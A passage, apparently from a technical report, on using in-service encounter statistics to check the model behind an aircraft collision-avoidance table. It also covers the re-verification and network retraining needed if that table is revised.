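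Monitoring in service can check the same assumptions after approval. *Assurance Case Along a Safety Continuum* (2022) proposes using performance data to keep testing the safety argument, alongside the usual compliance checks. A small fleet would have too few near mid-air collisions to measure their rate, but it would have enough ordinary encounters to compare with the encounter model. At the US radar estimate of one encounter every 48 flight hours, a fleet would have about 2,080 encounters in 100,000 hours. If aircraft cross in altitude in 11.4% of them, as in the encounter model, the operator should record about 238 crossings, give or take 15. A count of 312, or 15%, would be strong evidence that the fleet's traffic differs from the model's. Operators could check pilots' response times in the same way.

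If monitoring led the developers to revise the table, they would also have to renew the evidence of correctness. An aircraft that uses the table itself would need a new data file and a check that it loaded correctly. For a safety net, engineers would have to retrain the networks, compare them with the new table and rebuild the list of exceptions. Training alone took Christensen and colleagues 77 hours for HorizontalCAS and 269 hours for VerticalCAS.
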